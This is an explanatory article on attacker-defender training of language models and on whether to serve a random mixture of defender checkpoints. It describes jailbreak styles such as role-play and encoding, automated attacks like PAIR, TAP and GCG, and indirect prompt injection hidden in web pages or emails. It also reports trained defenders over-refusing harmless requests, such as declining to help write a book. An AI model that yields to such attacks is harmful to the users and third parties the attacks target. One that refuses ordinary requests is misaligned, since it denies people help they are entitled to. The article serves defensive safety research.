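# Serving a mixture of defender checkpoints from attacker-defender training of language models

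## How does attacker-defender training end with several defenders instead of one?

Attacker-defender training is a way to make a language model harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime or leaking a user's private data. Another, the defender, has to resist while staying useful to people with ordinary requests. Both learn from the result, so the attacks get harder as the defences improve. Older safety training relied on a fixed set of attacks. Its drawback, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSafeEvo*, is that the attacks stay the same while the defender changes.

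Most attacker-defender training methods produce one defender, but some produce several, with a probability for each. A developer can then deploy the whole set and pick a defender at random for each use according to those probabilities, or deploy a single model. The methods that produce several defenders do so by adding game theory to a training loop that all the methods share.

### The training loop

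Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a typical version, which they call Self-RedTeam. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt and rewrites it. Some seeds ask for something harmful, and the attacker disguises them. Others are innocent but resemble harmful ones (a request for a program that reads public government files, say), and the attacker makes them sound worse.
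2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and answers it.
3. A judge, which is another trained model, classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless, does the same for the answer, and checks whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns points for a safe answer, for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The attacker gets the same points with the sign flipped, apart from some side terms for format and for staying true to the seed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights, the numbers that fix how a network behaves, so that whatever scored well becomes more likely.

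The innocent seeds matter a good deal. Without them the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) contrasts Self-RedTeam, in which one network plays both attacker and defender, with AdvGame, which trains two networks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a network that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is unsafe as a defender almost by definition. They add that sharing weights can push the attacker into useless behaviour, such as refusing to attack.

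*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI trained an attacker in an attacker-defender loop, with computing power on the scale of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and then used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6, a production model.

### A game with two coins

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Wang and colleagues set up their training this way. The defender attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a score between −2 and +2 for safety and usefulness combined. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

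Matching pennies is a simple zero-sum game in which two players, here an attacker and a defender, each secretly pick heads or tails. The attacker wins a point if the coins match, and the defender wins a point if they differ. The table gives the attacker's winnings.

| | Defender picks heads | Defender picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks heads | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker picks tails | −1 | +1 |

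A best response is the choice that scores highest against a given opponent. If the defender always picks heads, the attacker's best response is heads, and it wins every time. Always picking tails fails the same way. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over its options. If it picks heads with probability *p*, the attacker's expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*p* from tails, and its best response earns the larger of these. That is 0.2 points a game at *p* = 0.6 and zero at *p* = 0.5, whatever the attacker picks.

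When both sides play half and half, neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium as the amount an opponent gains by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the same minimum expected score against every opponent.

In chat, unlike in matching pennies, the defender answers after reading the prompt. *MAGIC* (2026) models the exchange as a game in which the attacker moves first and a perfect defender gives the best answer to each prompt separately, even to prompts that the attacker would never send. Such a defender does not need to randomize. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result. If a flat refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero, then the defender at equilibrium gives every prompt an answer that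 the judge rates as safe. A defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it cannot score below zero on any prompt.

Real defenders fall short of that ideal, so chance matters again. A trained network has weak spots, and its weights are fixed before the attacker picks a prompt. Suppose one defender is vulnerable to role-play and another to fake error messages. An attacker who knows which one is answering will use the matching trick, but if the choice of network is secret, the attacker has to guess, as in matching pennies.

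### Double oracle and its learned version

With two coins, anyone can work out the right mixture by hand, but language models have too many options to list, because every possible setting of the weights is one. The double oracle algorithm therefore starts with a tiny version of the game and adds an option only when a player finds one that does better. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, and each side has one. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the algorithm to a 2003 paper by McMahan and co-authors.

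Matching pennies shows the whole procedure. The attacker wins if the coins match, and both players start with only heads, so the table has one cell, which the attacker wins. The defender's best response to heads is tails, so tails joins the defender's list. The attacker's best response is heads, which it already has. In the enlarged table, the defender puts all its probability on tails, so the attacker adds its best response, which is also tails. In the equilibrium of the complete table, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. Neither player can find an improvement, so the algorithm stops.

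The defender played heads with probability zero after one round and one half after the next. If it had discarded heads after the first of those rounds, it could not have reached the right answer, which is why it keeps old strategies.

In a game with a finite number of strategies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game, but it may have to list every strategy first. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example, because the only equilibrium of that game plays each of the three strategies a third of the time. The paper also cites evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs fewer strategies as play gets longer.

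Their own contribution was policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which replaces the exact steps of double oracle with learned ones. A strategy becomes a policy, meaning a trained network. Applied to an attacker and a defender, PSRO runs as follows:

1. Start each side's population, its set of saved models, with one policy.
2. Play the attackers against the defenders many times and write the average results into a table. This table is the restricted game.
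3. Solve the table for a mixed strategy on each side.
4. Train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against the defenders' mixture, with a fresh draw from that mixture in every episode. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture in the same way.
5. Add both to their populations, play the missing match-ups, and return to step 3. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when new models barely gain anything.

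Step 4 is easier than the live contest in Self-RedTeam in one way, because the opponents' weights stay frozen while the new model learns, which gives it a stable target. Step 5 takes a lot of sampling, because going from four models a side to five adds nine match-ups, and each takes many sample conversations to estimate. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) develops the Gamified Red-teaming Solver, which is PSRO with language models on both sides.

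When PSRO stops, it leaves a set of saved defenders and a probability for each, such as 0, 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 if there are five. The defenders with a probability above zero, three in this case, form the support of the mixture. PSRO does not merge them. The newest defender is the best reply that training found to the last mixture of attackers, and it can have faults that earlier defenders lack.

### How far to trust the probabilities

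The guarantee for double oracle assumes exact best responses, but reinforcement learning only finds approximate ones. If a new attacker fails to beat the defenders' mixture, either no attacker can beat it or training did not find one that can. Bighashdel and colleagues note that measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true figure.

In step 3, Lanctot and colleagues had the solver give every policy a minimum share of the mixture, γ/(*K* + 1) for *K* + 1 policies, because they worried that new policies would overfit to a few opponents. In their poker experiments, γ = 0.4 reduced exploitability the most. With eleven saved policies, that setting gives each one at least 3.6% of the draws, so if ten were poor, more than a third of draws would still go to a poor policy. The minimum makes sense in training, where variety among opponents helps, but not when serving users. A developer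 who wants to deploy the mixture should solve the table again without the minimum, which takes very little computation.

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety is not a zero-sum game. If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse. This probably improves training, but it weakens the case for the mixture, because outside zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed minimum reward against every opponent, and equilibria are much harder to compute.

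Each entry in the table is also an average over seed prompts that the developer chose, while a real attacker picks the topic. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) makes a more general point in work on capture-the-flag games, that an equilibrium protects the average over hidden circumstances but gives no guarantee once the opponent can shift them. A defender mixture that looks balanced over all harms could be weak on one of them, and a table with a single number per match-up would not show this.

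### Self-play keeps only the latest weights

In plain self-play, a model trains against its current self and overwrites its weights as it learns. Self-RedTeam works this way, so it ends with one network. Lanctot and colleagues show that several training schemes differ only in which opponents a learner meets. In iterated best response, the learner meets only the opponent's newest saved policy. In fictitious play, it meets all the saved policies equally often, and in double oracle, the equilibrium of the payoff table determines how often it meets each one.

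In the coin example, the two sides cycle endlessly if each tracks only its newest opponent. The defender switches to tails, the attacker follows, the defender goes back to heads, and the attacker follows again. Whenever training stops, some attacker beats the last defender every time. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, make the same criticism of an earlier system for evolving problem-solving programs, which kept no lasting pool of past strategies and was, in their view, more prone to cycling.

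It is less clear how much this affects language models. Wallace and colleagues call their self-play training healthy and stable, with the attacker adapting as the defenders improved. They trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders that were all learning at the same time. Their published procedure picks a defender for each training scenario, but it includes no payoff table and doesn't solve for an equilibrium, so it doesn't produce a mixed strategy whose probabilities a developer could use for serving.

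### Two things called checkpoints

A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in training, and the word covers two rather different cases here.

One way is to save snapshots of the defender's weights during a single run, with each snapshot continuing from the one before. Neighbouring snapshots share most of their training, so they probably share many weak spots, though a run that cycles could produce snapshots with quite different ones. The snapshots come without probabilities and weren't trained to complement each other. A developer can still build a mixture by playing them against a set of attackers and solving the resulting payoff table for the probabilities.

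The other case is the population member in PSRO. In the basic version, each new member starts training from scratch against its own mixture of opponents. Lanctot and colleagues list this as a drawback, because each round may require relearning basic skills. Language models do not start from nothing, though. Ma and colleagues, for example, start the attacker in every round from the same fine-tuned model, so the members share a base and diverge from there. A warm start falls between the two cases, with a new member beginning from earlier ones. Ke and colleagues do this with programs instead of networks.

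How much the defenders differ affects how much a mixture can help, since choosing at random among near-copies hides very little from an attacker. It also affects whether it makes sense to average two sets of weights into one.

### What a developer can ship

There are four main options once training is over. A served mixture keeps the defenders in the support available and draws one to answer, using the probabilities from the table. The final checkpoint is the defender at the end of training, which is the natural product of self-play and the newest member of the population in PSRO. An averaged checkpoint is a single network whose weights are the mean of several checkpoints' weights. AdvGame already keeps a similar running average during training to generate its practice data. A distilled model is a single new network trained to imitate the served mixture's answers.

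## Which language-model systems have been trained this way, and what did their makers deploy?

Developers who train language models against a learning attacker have so far usually kept a single defender. Of the six systems described here, only the Gamified Red-teaming Solver of Ma and colleagues ends with a mixture of defenders. Ma and colleagues did not deploy the mixture or report any experiment that treats it as a finished product. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame train chat models and each end with one defender. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also ends with one, although it trains that defender against a pool of earlier opponents. Its defender is an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email and web pages. OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders and used it to harden one production model, GPT-5.6.

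| System | Source | How the two sides learn | Defender at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamified Red-teaming Solver | Ma and colleagues | Each new model trains against the other side's mixture | Several, with a probability for each |
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | One network plays both roles | That network |
| MAGIC | *MAGIC* | Two networks take turns | One network |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | Two networks learn at the same time | A running average of one network's weights |
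| CoER | Zhang and colleagues | Two networks learn against current and earlier opponents | One chosen checkpoint, after further training |
| GPT-Red | Wallace and colleagues | One attacker learns against many defenders | GPT-5.6, a single model |

### The one mixture, and what its makers tested

Ma and colleagues started their attacker, defender and judge from the same small chat model, which has 3 billion weights. They trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a much smaller set of additional ones, so the members of a population can share most of their weights.

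Each training conversation has three rounds. The first prompt is written by a human and comes from a fixed dataset, and the attacker writes the next two after seeing the defender's earlier answers. The judge gives each answer a toxicity score, positive for harmful and negative for safe. The attacker's reward is that score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's total. Training one new model took about 20,000 of these conversations, and the solver ran for 15 iterations.

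Attack success in the opening round fell from 52% to 1%, but that round is an easier test because its prompts come from the training dataset and never adapt to the defender. In the later rounds, a trained attacker writes the prompts, and attack success settled at about 10% once the two sides had reached their approximate equilibrium. Both sides had improved by then. The last attacker raised attack success against an untrained defender from 40% to 70%, while the trained defenders cut an untrained attacker's success from 40% to almost nothing. Exploitability, the paper's most direct measure of the mixtures, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8.

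The paper also compares the solver with ordinary one-sided training. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender beat it easily, with an average toxicity of +10.02. An attacker trained alone averaged only −6.90 against the solver's defence, which is well on the safe side. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether that defence was one member of the population or the whole mixture.

The tests with models from outside the game covered no defenders and only two attackers, from iterations 5 and 12. The targets were eight open models with 7 billion weights or more. Against OpenChat-3.5, the iteration-12 attacker succeeded in 56% of third rounds, compared with 28% for an attacker trained only on example attacks and 19% for one trained against a fixed defender. Against Llama-2-70B-chat, the same three attackers succeeded 13%, 0% and 3% of the time. The iteration-5 attacker was no better than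 the simpler ones on several targets, so members of one population can differ a lot in strength.

Ma and colleagues used single attackers here because they see an equilibrium as a defensive idea, in which the population as a whole gives the best worst-case result. Someone attacking one particular model needs only a member of the population that exploits it. This is sensible, but by that reasoning the defenders' mixture is the part most worth testing as a whole, and the paper does not include such a test.

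The defenders in this mixture may also have differed little from each other. The variety bonus was meant to broaden the attacks, and Ma and colleagues report that variety among defenders was hard to get because refusing is such a strong strategy. Their judge scored refusals well, so the defenders learned to open with "As an AI Language Model" and then decline. When the researchers filtered out typical refusal phrases during scoring, the defenders found other ways to refuse. A random draw among defenders that refuse in much the same way would add little.

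Refusals also make a model less useful, and the defender's reward includes nothing for being helpful. The only protection for helpfulness is a separate training term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. In one sample conversation, which Ma and colleagues present as a successful defence, the trained defender tells a user who wants to write a book about education that it cannot write books. They measured helpfulness in a side experiment on conversation length, where defenders trained on three to five rounds lost less of it than those trained on one or two. They give no over-refusal rate for the mixture or its members.

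### How the chat systems arrive at one defender

Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. After training, a developer runs the single trained network in the defender's role.

*MAGIC* trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, freezing one while the other learns. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so before this, *MAGIC* teaches the attacker 20 rewriting strategies, such as role-play and persuasion, using examples that each include written-out reasoning. The algorithm returns one attacker and one defender.

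They did, however, save models along the way. To see whether the attacker was improving, they played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attacker grew stronger early on, the defender adapted quickly, and the results then stabilized. They could have solved the resulting payoff table for a defender mixture and compared that mixture with the last defender, but they used the table only to track training.

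AdvGame's final defender is an average. Paulus and colleagues keep a second copy of the defender whose weights follow those of the learning network, and this copy is what the algorithm returns. At each step the update is

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights,

with γ = 0.95. Taken literally, the formula puts 95% of the weight on the current network, so the average is nearly the latest checkpoint. But Paulus and colleagues call γ a decay rate, which normally means the share kept from the old average. On that reading, the average reaches back about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps, in a run of at most 1,000. Either way it blends close neighbours from one run, which is a much milder operation than merging population members that trained against different opponents.

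When the researchers generated practice conversations with the latest weights instead of the averaged ones, attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on a second test, which uses disguised harmful requests. They suggest that training on the latest weights makes the model overfit to recent changes. The comparison concerns only how to generate training data, so it doesn't establish whether the averaged weights are better to deploy than the final ones.

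### How safe and how useful the single defenders are

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut attack success by up to 95% across 14 safety tests in models that had already had standard safety training. That figure is a maximum, so the typical reduction could be much smaller. The later papers are more informative because they retested Self-RedTeam alongside their own systems.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, which both later papers used. The HarmBench rows cover harmful requests inside ready-made jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a strong reference model's answer.

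| Test on Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Tester | Original | Self-RedTeam | Tester's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| HarmBench, attack success | *MAGIC* | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | *MAGIC* | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | Paulus and colleagues | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
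| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | *MAGIC* | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Paulus and colleagues | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | *MAGIC* | 33.7 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

Both teams tested the Self-RedTeam checkpoint that Liu and colleagues published, and they found broadly similar effects even though one used GPT-4o as the safety judge and the other used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier. Their figures for their own systems warrant more caution. Qwen3Guard also supplied the reward during the MAGIC defender's training, so that defender could easily have picked up the classifier's blind spots.

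Attacks that search for a new prompt against each defender are a harder test. MAGIC used several of them, with GPT-4o as the judge. In PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. MAGIC's training reduced attack success from 44.4% to 25.3% under PAIR, from 63.8% to 35.6% under TAP, and from 75.0% to 54.7% under AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of these attacks. In conversations over several turns, where an attacker counts as successful if any of ten approaches to a request works, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

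AdvGame does better in its own paper, where PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable, since TAP was already much weaker against the undefended model in one than in the other. AdvGame's defender is less secure against GCG, which searches for strings of odd-looking characters instead of readable text and still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues say they concentrated on attacks that a person could read.

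Qwen models generally remained useful after this training. AdvGame's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 55.5% to 61.3%. MAGIC's 7-billion-weight defender followed detailed instructions about as well as the original model, but its 14-billion-weight defender's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

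AdvGame's results were less favorable on Llama-3.1-8B, where the defender answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but odd-looking requests, against 98.8% for the original model. A plain-language summary by Paulus and colleagues describes the defender as "just as helpful on normal questions". That matches the general tests, where scores barely moved or improved, but not the WildJailbreak result. On XSTest, another set of harmless questions, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal on several kinds of harmless request before concluding that a defender is safe to ship.

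Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate much more in a retest than in the published results. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version from the public code, and its win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. Liu and colleagues had published figures, which the MAGIC developers copied, showing a fall from 24.2% to 21.4%. Liu and colleagues warn that training on the game's reward alone can hurt ordinary conversation, so they optionally mix in supervised training during the reinforcement learning. Differences in that supervised training could explain part of the gap, as could ordinary variation between training runs.

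The value of training the attacker also depends on the measure. Freezing AdvGame's attacker barely changed attack success on HarmBench (from 4.7% to 5.1%) but nearly doubled it on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%. Freezing MAGIC's attacker lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%, but also cut the defender's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.2% to 23.5%. This suggests that a defender facing the same attacker throughout training can become safer partly by becoming less useful.

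### Pools of past opponents

CoER is closer to PSRO than the three chat systems are, because it saves earlier attackers and defenders and brings them back as opponents. It deals with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read while working for its user. The attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise later ones after seeing what the agent did. The defender earns 1 point for finishing the task without being compromised, loses 0.2 for failing the task safely, and loses 1 if the attack works, whether or not it finishes the task.

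Zhang and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-9B and train an attacker and a defender together. Training against earlier attackers helps the defender keep resisting old attacks, and training against earlier defenders gives the attacker a wider range of behaviour to exploit. The researchers then select the defender checkpoint with the highest reward during training, from step 430. They run the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and keep the conversations in which those models finished the task safely. Finally, they train the selected defender to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, made up of these conversations and some successful runs in which no injection was triggered.

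The table gives averages over three evaluation runs. The attack success and safe completion figures come from 1,187 tasks with an adaptive attacker. Safe completion means the agent finished the task and the attack failed.

| Defender (%) | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success | Safe completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| After training on fixed attack templates | 75.6 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
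| After joint training, current opponents only | 80.0 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| After joint training with opponent pools | 79.2 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| After the demonstrations as well | 80.5 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

The opponent pools improve each of the two attack measures by only about two percentage points. That margin is small, given that repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint vary by about one point and the table doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. In a separate comparison of single runs, safe completion was 51.7% without pools, between 52% and 53% with a pool on one side, and 54.1% with pools on both. The rate rises as pools are added, as one would hope, but the differences are again small.

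The demonstrations account for most of the improvement. An attack success rate of 0.2% is two or three successes in 1,187 tasks, and performance on tasks without an attack did not drop. The pools still contributed, because the saved attackers produced the injections used for the demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues matched the teacher models, the amount of data and the number of updates, demonstrations from the saved attackers worked better than standard ones, and starting from the jointly trained defender also helped. The evaluation attacker adapts its injections within a task, but its weights are the same for every defender, so the 0.2% is not a measure of how well the final model would resist an attacker trained against it.

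Zhang and colleagues saved a pool of defenders but used them only during training. In their final evaluation, they tested one frozen defender and did not compare it with drawing defenders at random from the pool. They describe ARLAS, another system for web agents, as training the attacker and defender together but saving only earlier attackers, so it has no pool of defenders to draw from.

GPT-Red has the widest variety of defenders of the six systems, and is the only one whose attacks were used to train a production model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Zhang and colleagues describe its attacker as refining injections by repeatedly querying a defender, across many kinds of environment. Varied defenders give the attacker more weaknesses to look for. CoER uses its population in the same way. In both cases, the developer trains one model on the attacks and drops the other defenders.

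## When can a mixture be safer than its best member?

A mixture can be safer than every defender in it if the attacker must commit to a prompt before a defender is drawn and the defenders fail on different prompts. The gain can be large when every available defender has a serious weakness, and shrinks once training produces a defender without one. In theory, a good enough single model does not need mixing, because it reads each prompt before it answers.

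### The minimax argument

This example has two defenders, A and B, and two styles of attack. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to act as a character who would comply. In encoding, the attacker writes the request in a cipher or other code. The attack success rates below are hypothetical.

| Defender served | Role-play | Encoding | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5% | 40% | 40% |
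| B alone | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| 5/12 A and 7/12 B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

If the developer serves A with probability *p* and B otherwise, role-play succeeds 5*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 − 30*p* percent of the time, and encoding succeeds 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 30*p* percent of the time. Raising *p* lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the worst case is lowest when the two are equal, at *p* = 5/12, where both are 22.5%.

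No other mixture of A and B does better. An attacker who uses each style half the time succeeds against A at (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5% and against B at (35 + 10)/2 = 22.5%, and so succeeds at 22.5% against every mixture of the two. By the minimax theorem, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the lowest success rate the defender can hold the attacker to equals the highest rate the attacker can guarantee.

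Mixing prevents the attacker from picking the style that suits the defender. It doesn't make either defender stronger, since both already averaged 22.5% over the two styles. The attacker may know the weights of both networks and the probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret. If the attacker can tell which defender is about to answer, the success rate is 40% when A comes up and 35% when B does, or about 37% overall, which is worse than serving B alone. The 22.5% is also a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can retry until a vulnerable defender comes up will do better.

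The defenders must also fail on different prompts. If an attacker nests a role-play inside an encoded message, and this works 35% of the time against both A and B, then the attacker can succeed at least 35% of the time against any mixture of the two. No mixture is then safer than B alone.

Now suppose training continues and produces a defender C, which loses to role-play 20% of the time and to encoding 18% of the time. C alone has a worst case of 20%, already better than the best mixture of A and B. The best mixture of all three uses A with probability 2/37, or about 5%, and C the rest of the time, for a worst case of 19.2%. It leaves out B because C is weaker against role-play than encoding, and B is even weaker than C against role-play. A's share is small because C's two loss rates are only two points apart, and shifting probability from C to A raises the loss rate on encoding faster than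 it lowers the loss rate on role-play.

An improvement of 0.8 points is also hard to verify. With success rates near 20%, it takes roughly 20,000 attempts against each option to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

### Evidence from randomized classifiers

Researchers had already studied randomized classifiers for images, which draw one of several networks for each image, much as a served mixture would. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A randomized classifier's adversarial risk is its average chance of giving a wrong label when the attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image without knowing the draw.

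In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated the contest between attacker and classifier as a zero-sum game in which the attacker pays a small penalty for altering images. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if both sides play deterministically, because once a classifier adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also proved that any single classifier can be mixed with a second one to get a lower worst-case risk than it has alone. The second classifier is the best response to the attack that works best on the first.

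The proof came with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The first network trained on adversarial examples in the usual way, and the second trained on examples that fooled the first. A mixture that used the second network at random 20% of the time classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that two teams, one of which they led, later broke the defence with stronger attacks. The proof still holds, but it applies to exact best responses, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

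Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomize too and dropped the penalty. In their opening example, half of the data sits at position 0 on a line and has the label −1. The other half has the label +1 and is split evenly between positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another only to the right of 1/2. The attacker can make either classifier get every point wrong, so each has an adversarial risk of 1.

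Choosing between the two classifiers with a coin flip reduces the risk to 3/4. The attacker can move a point at 0 to the left, which fools one classifier, or to the right, which fools the other, but cannot do both. Both classifiers still misclassify points labelled +1, because the attacker can move them to 0. Meunier and colleagues also proved that when both sides can randomize, the lowest risk the classifier can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee, and that mixtures can come arbitrarily close to this value.

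### How much the members have to differ

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture beats its best member. For each image, they take the total probability of the members that some change could fool, and subtract the largest probability that any one change could fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the coin game. Their formula is

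risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

The mixture is safer than its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. That difference is the risk added by sometimes drawing weaker members.

Two of their examples show how much the benefit of mixing can vary. In one, the attacker can fool each classifier in an infinite family every time, but never any two of them with the same change. Each member has a risk of 1, while an even mixture over the family has a risk of 0. In the other, the classifiers' boundaries are parallel, so either a change that fools a strict classifier also fools the more lenient ones, or the reverse holds. The gap is zero, and no mixture beats the best member. Defenders that differ only in how readily they refuse would resemble the parallel classifiers.

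Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, with two members, either an even draw is best or one member alone is at least as good. The even draw is better than both members only when the share of images on which both can be fooled, but never by the same change, exceeds the difference between their risks. It can at most halve the risk of the weaker member. In the CIFAR-10 mixture of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker could fool the second network on every image. They put the first network's accuracy at 42%, so the two risks differed by 42 percentage points. An even draw would therefore have been better than the first network alone only if, on more than 42% of all images, both networks could be fooled but never by the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this is hard to achieve because attacks tend to transfer from one network to another.

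Their optimum is an even draw, while the best mixture of A and B was 5/12 to 7/12. The two cases assume different attackers. In the table for A and B, the attacker chooses a single style for all requests, whereas an attacker on images picks the best change for each image. A real attacker with a particular request in mind is closer to the attacker on images, and this difference can change the result completely.

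Take 100 harmful requests and assume each defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The table then fixes how many requests each attack wins, but not which ones. Two arrangements that fit the table are:

- **The same requests.** Encoding beats A on requests 1 to 40 and B on requests 1 to 10. Role-play beats A on requests 1 to 5 and B on requests 1 to 35. Encoding then beats both defenders on requests 1 to 10. On requests 11 to 35, the attacker has to guess between encoding, which beats only A, and role-play, which beats only B. On requests 36 to 40 only A is vulnerable. An even draw loses 10 + 12.5 + 2.5 = 25 requests on average, still much better than B's 35.
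- **Different requests.** A fails as before, but role-play beats B on requests 66 to 100, and encoding beats B on requests 66 to 75. The attacker never has to guess, because only one defender is vulnerable on any given request and the attacker knows which style works on it. The mixture loses 40*p* + 35(1 − *p*) requests, so B alone is best.

Serving A and B together clearly helps in one case and doesn't help in the other, although both cases have the same table of averages. The 0.8-point gain from adding A to C could disappear even more easily. If C's encoding failures all fall on requests where role-play also works, C fails on 20 requests in 100, half as many as A, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's limit rules out any gain from adding A.

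A developer can check whether a mixture is safer than its best member without running more conversations, by keeping the result for each request, defender and attack instead of only the averages. The developer can then calculate the best probability of serving each defender, assuming the attacker may choose a different attack for each request. PSRO's payoff table leaves out these per-request results because it has only one average per pair of models.

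### When one deterministic classifier does as well

But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that if there are only two labels, then for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one with the same or lower adversarial risk. The deterministic classifier adds up the probabilities of drawing each member that answers "yes", and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a fixed threshold. The randomized classifier's risk is at least the average risk over all thresholds, so at least one threshold does as well or better.

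The example from Meunier and colleagues illustrates this. The coin flip answers +1 half the time when the input is above 1/2 or below −1/2, and never in between. A threshold below one half gives a classifier that always answers +1 outside that middle range, with a risk of 1. A threshold of one half or more gives one that always answers −1, with a risk of 1/2. The average of these risks is 3/4, the same as the coin flip's, so the better of the two classifiers has a lower risk than the coin flip.

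However, the classifier that always answers −1 can't tell the labels apart, so without an attacker it's wrong half the time, while the coin flip is wrong a quarter of the time. It does well under attack for the same reason as a defender that refuses everything. "At least as robust" refers only to risk under attack, and a vote can do better on that measure by giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs.

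For a chat defender, the two labels could be "refuse" and "answer", and the vote could be a rule that refuses whenever A or B would refuse. An attack then succeeds only if the same prompt beats both defenders. That happens on 10 requests out of 100 in the arrangement where A and B fail on the same requests, compared with 25 for the best random choice, and on none in the other arrangement, compared with 35. But the rule also refuses every harmless request that either defender would refuse, and the developer has to run both models each time. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the extra computation for recent voting ensembles at four to five times that of a single network. Their own randomized ensembles aim only to match the robustness of those votes with a fraction of the computation. Drawing one defender at random also saves computation, since only one network has to answer.

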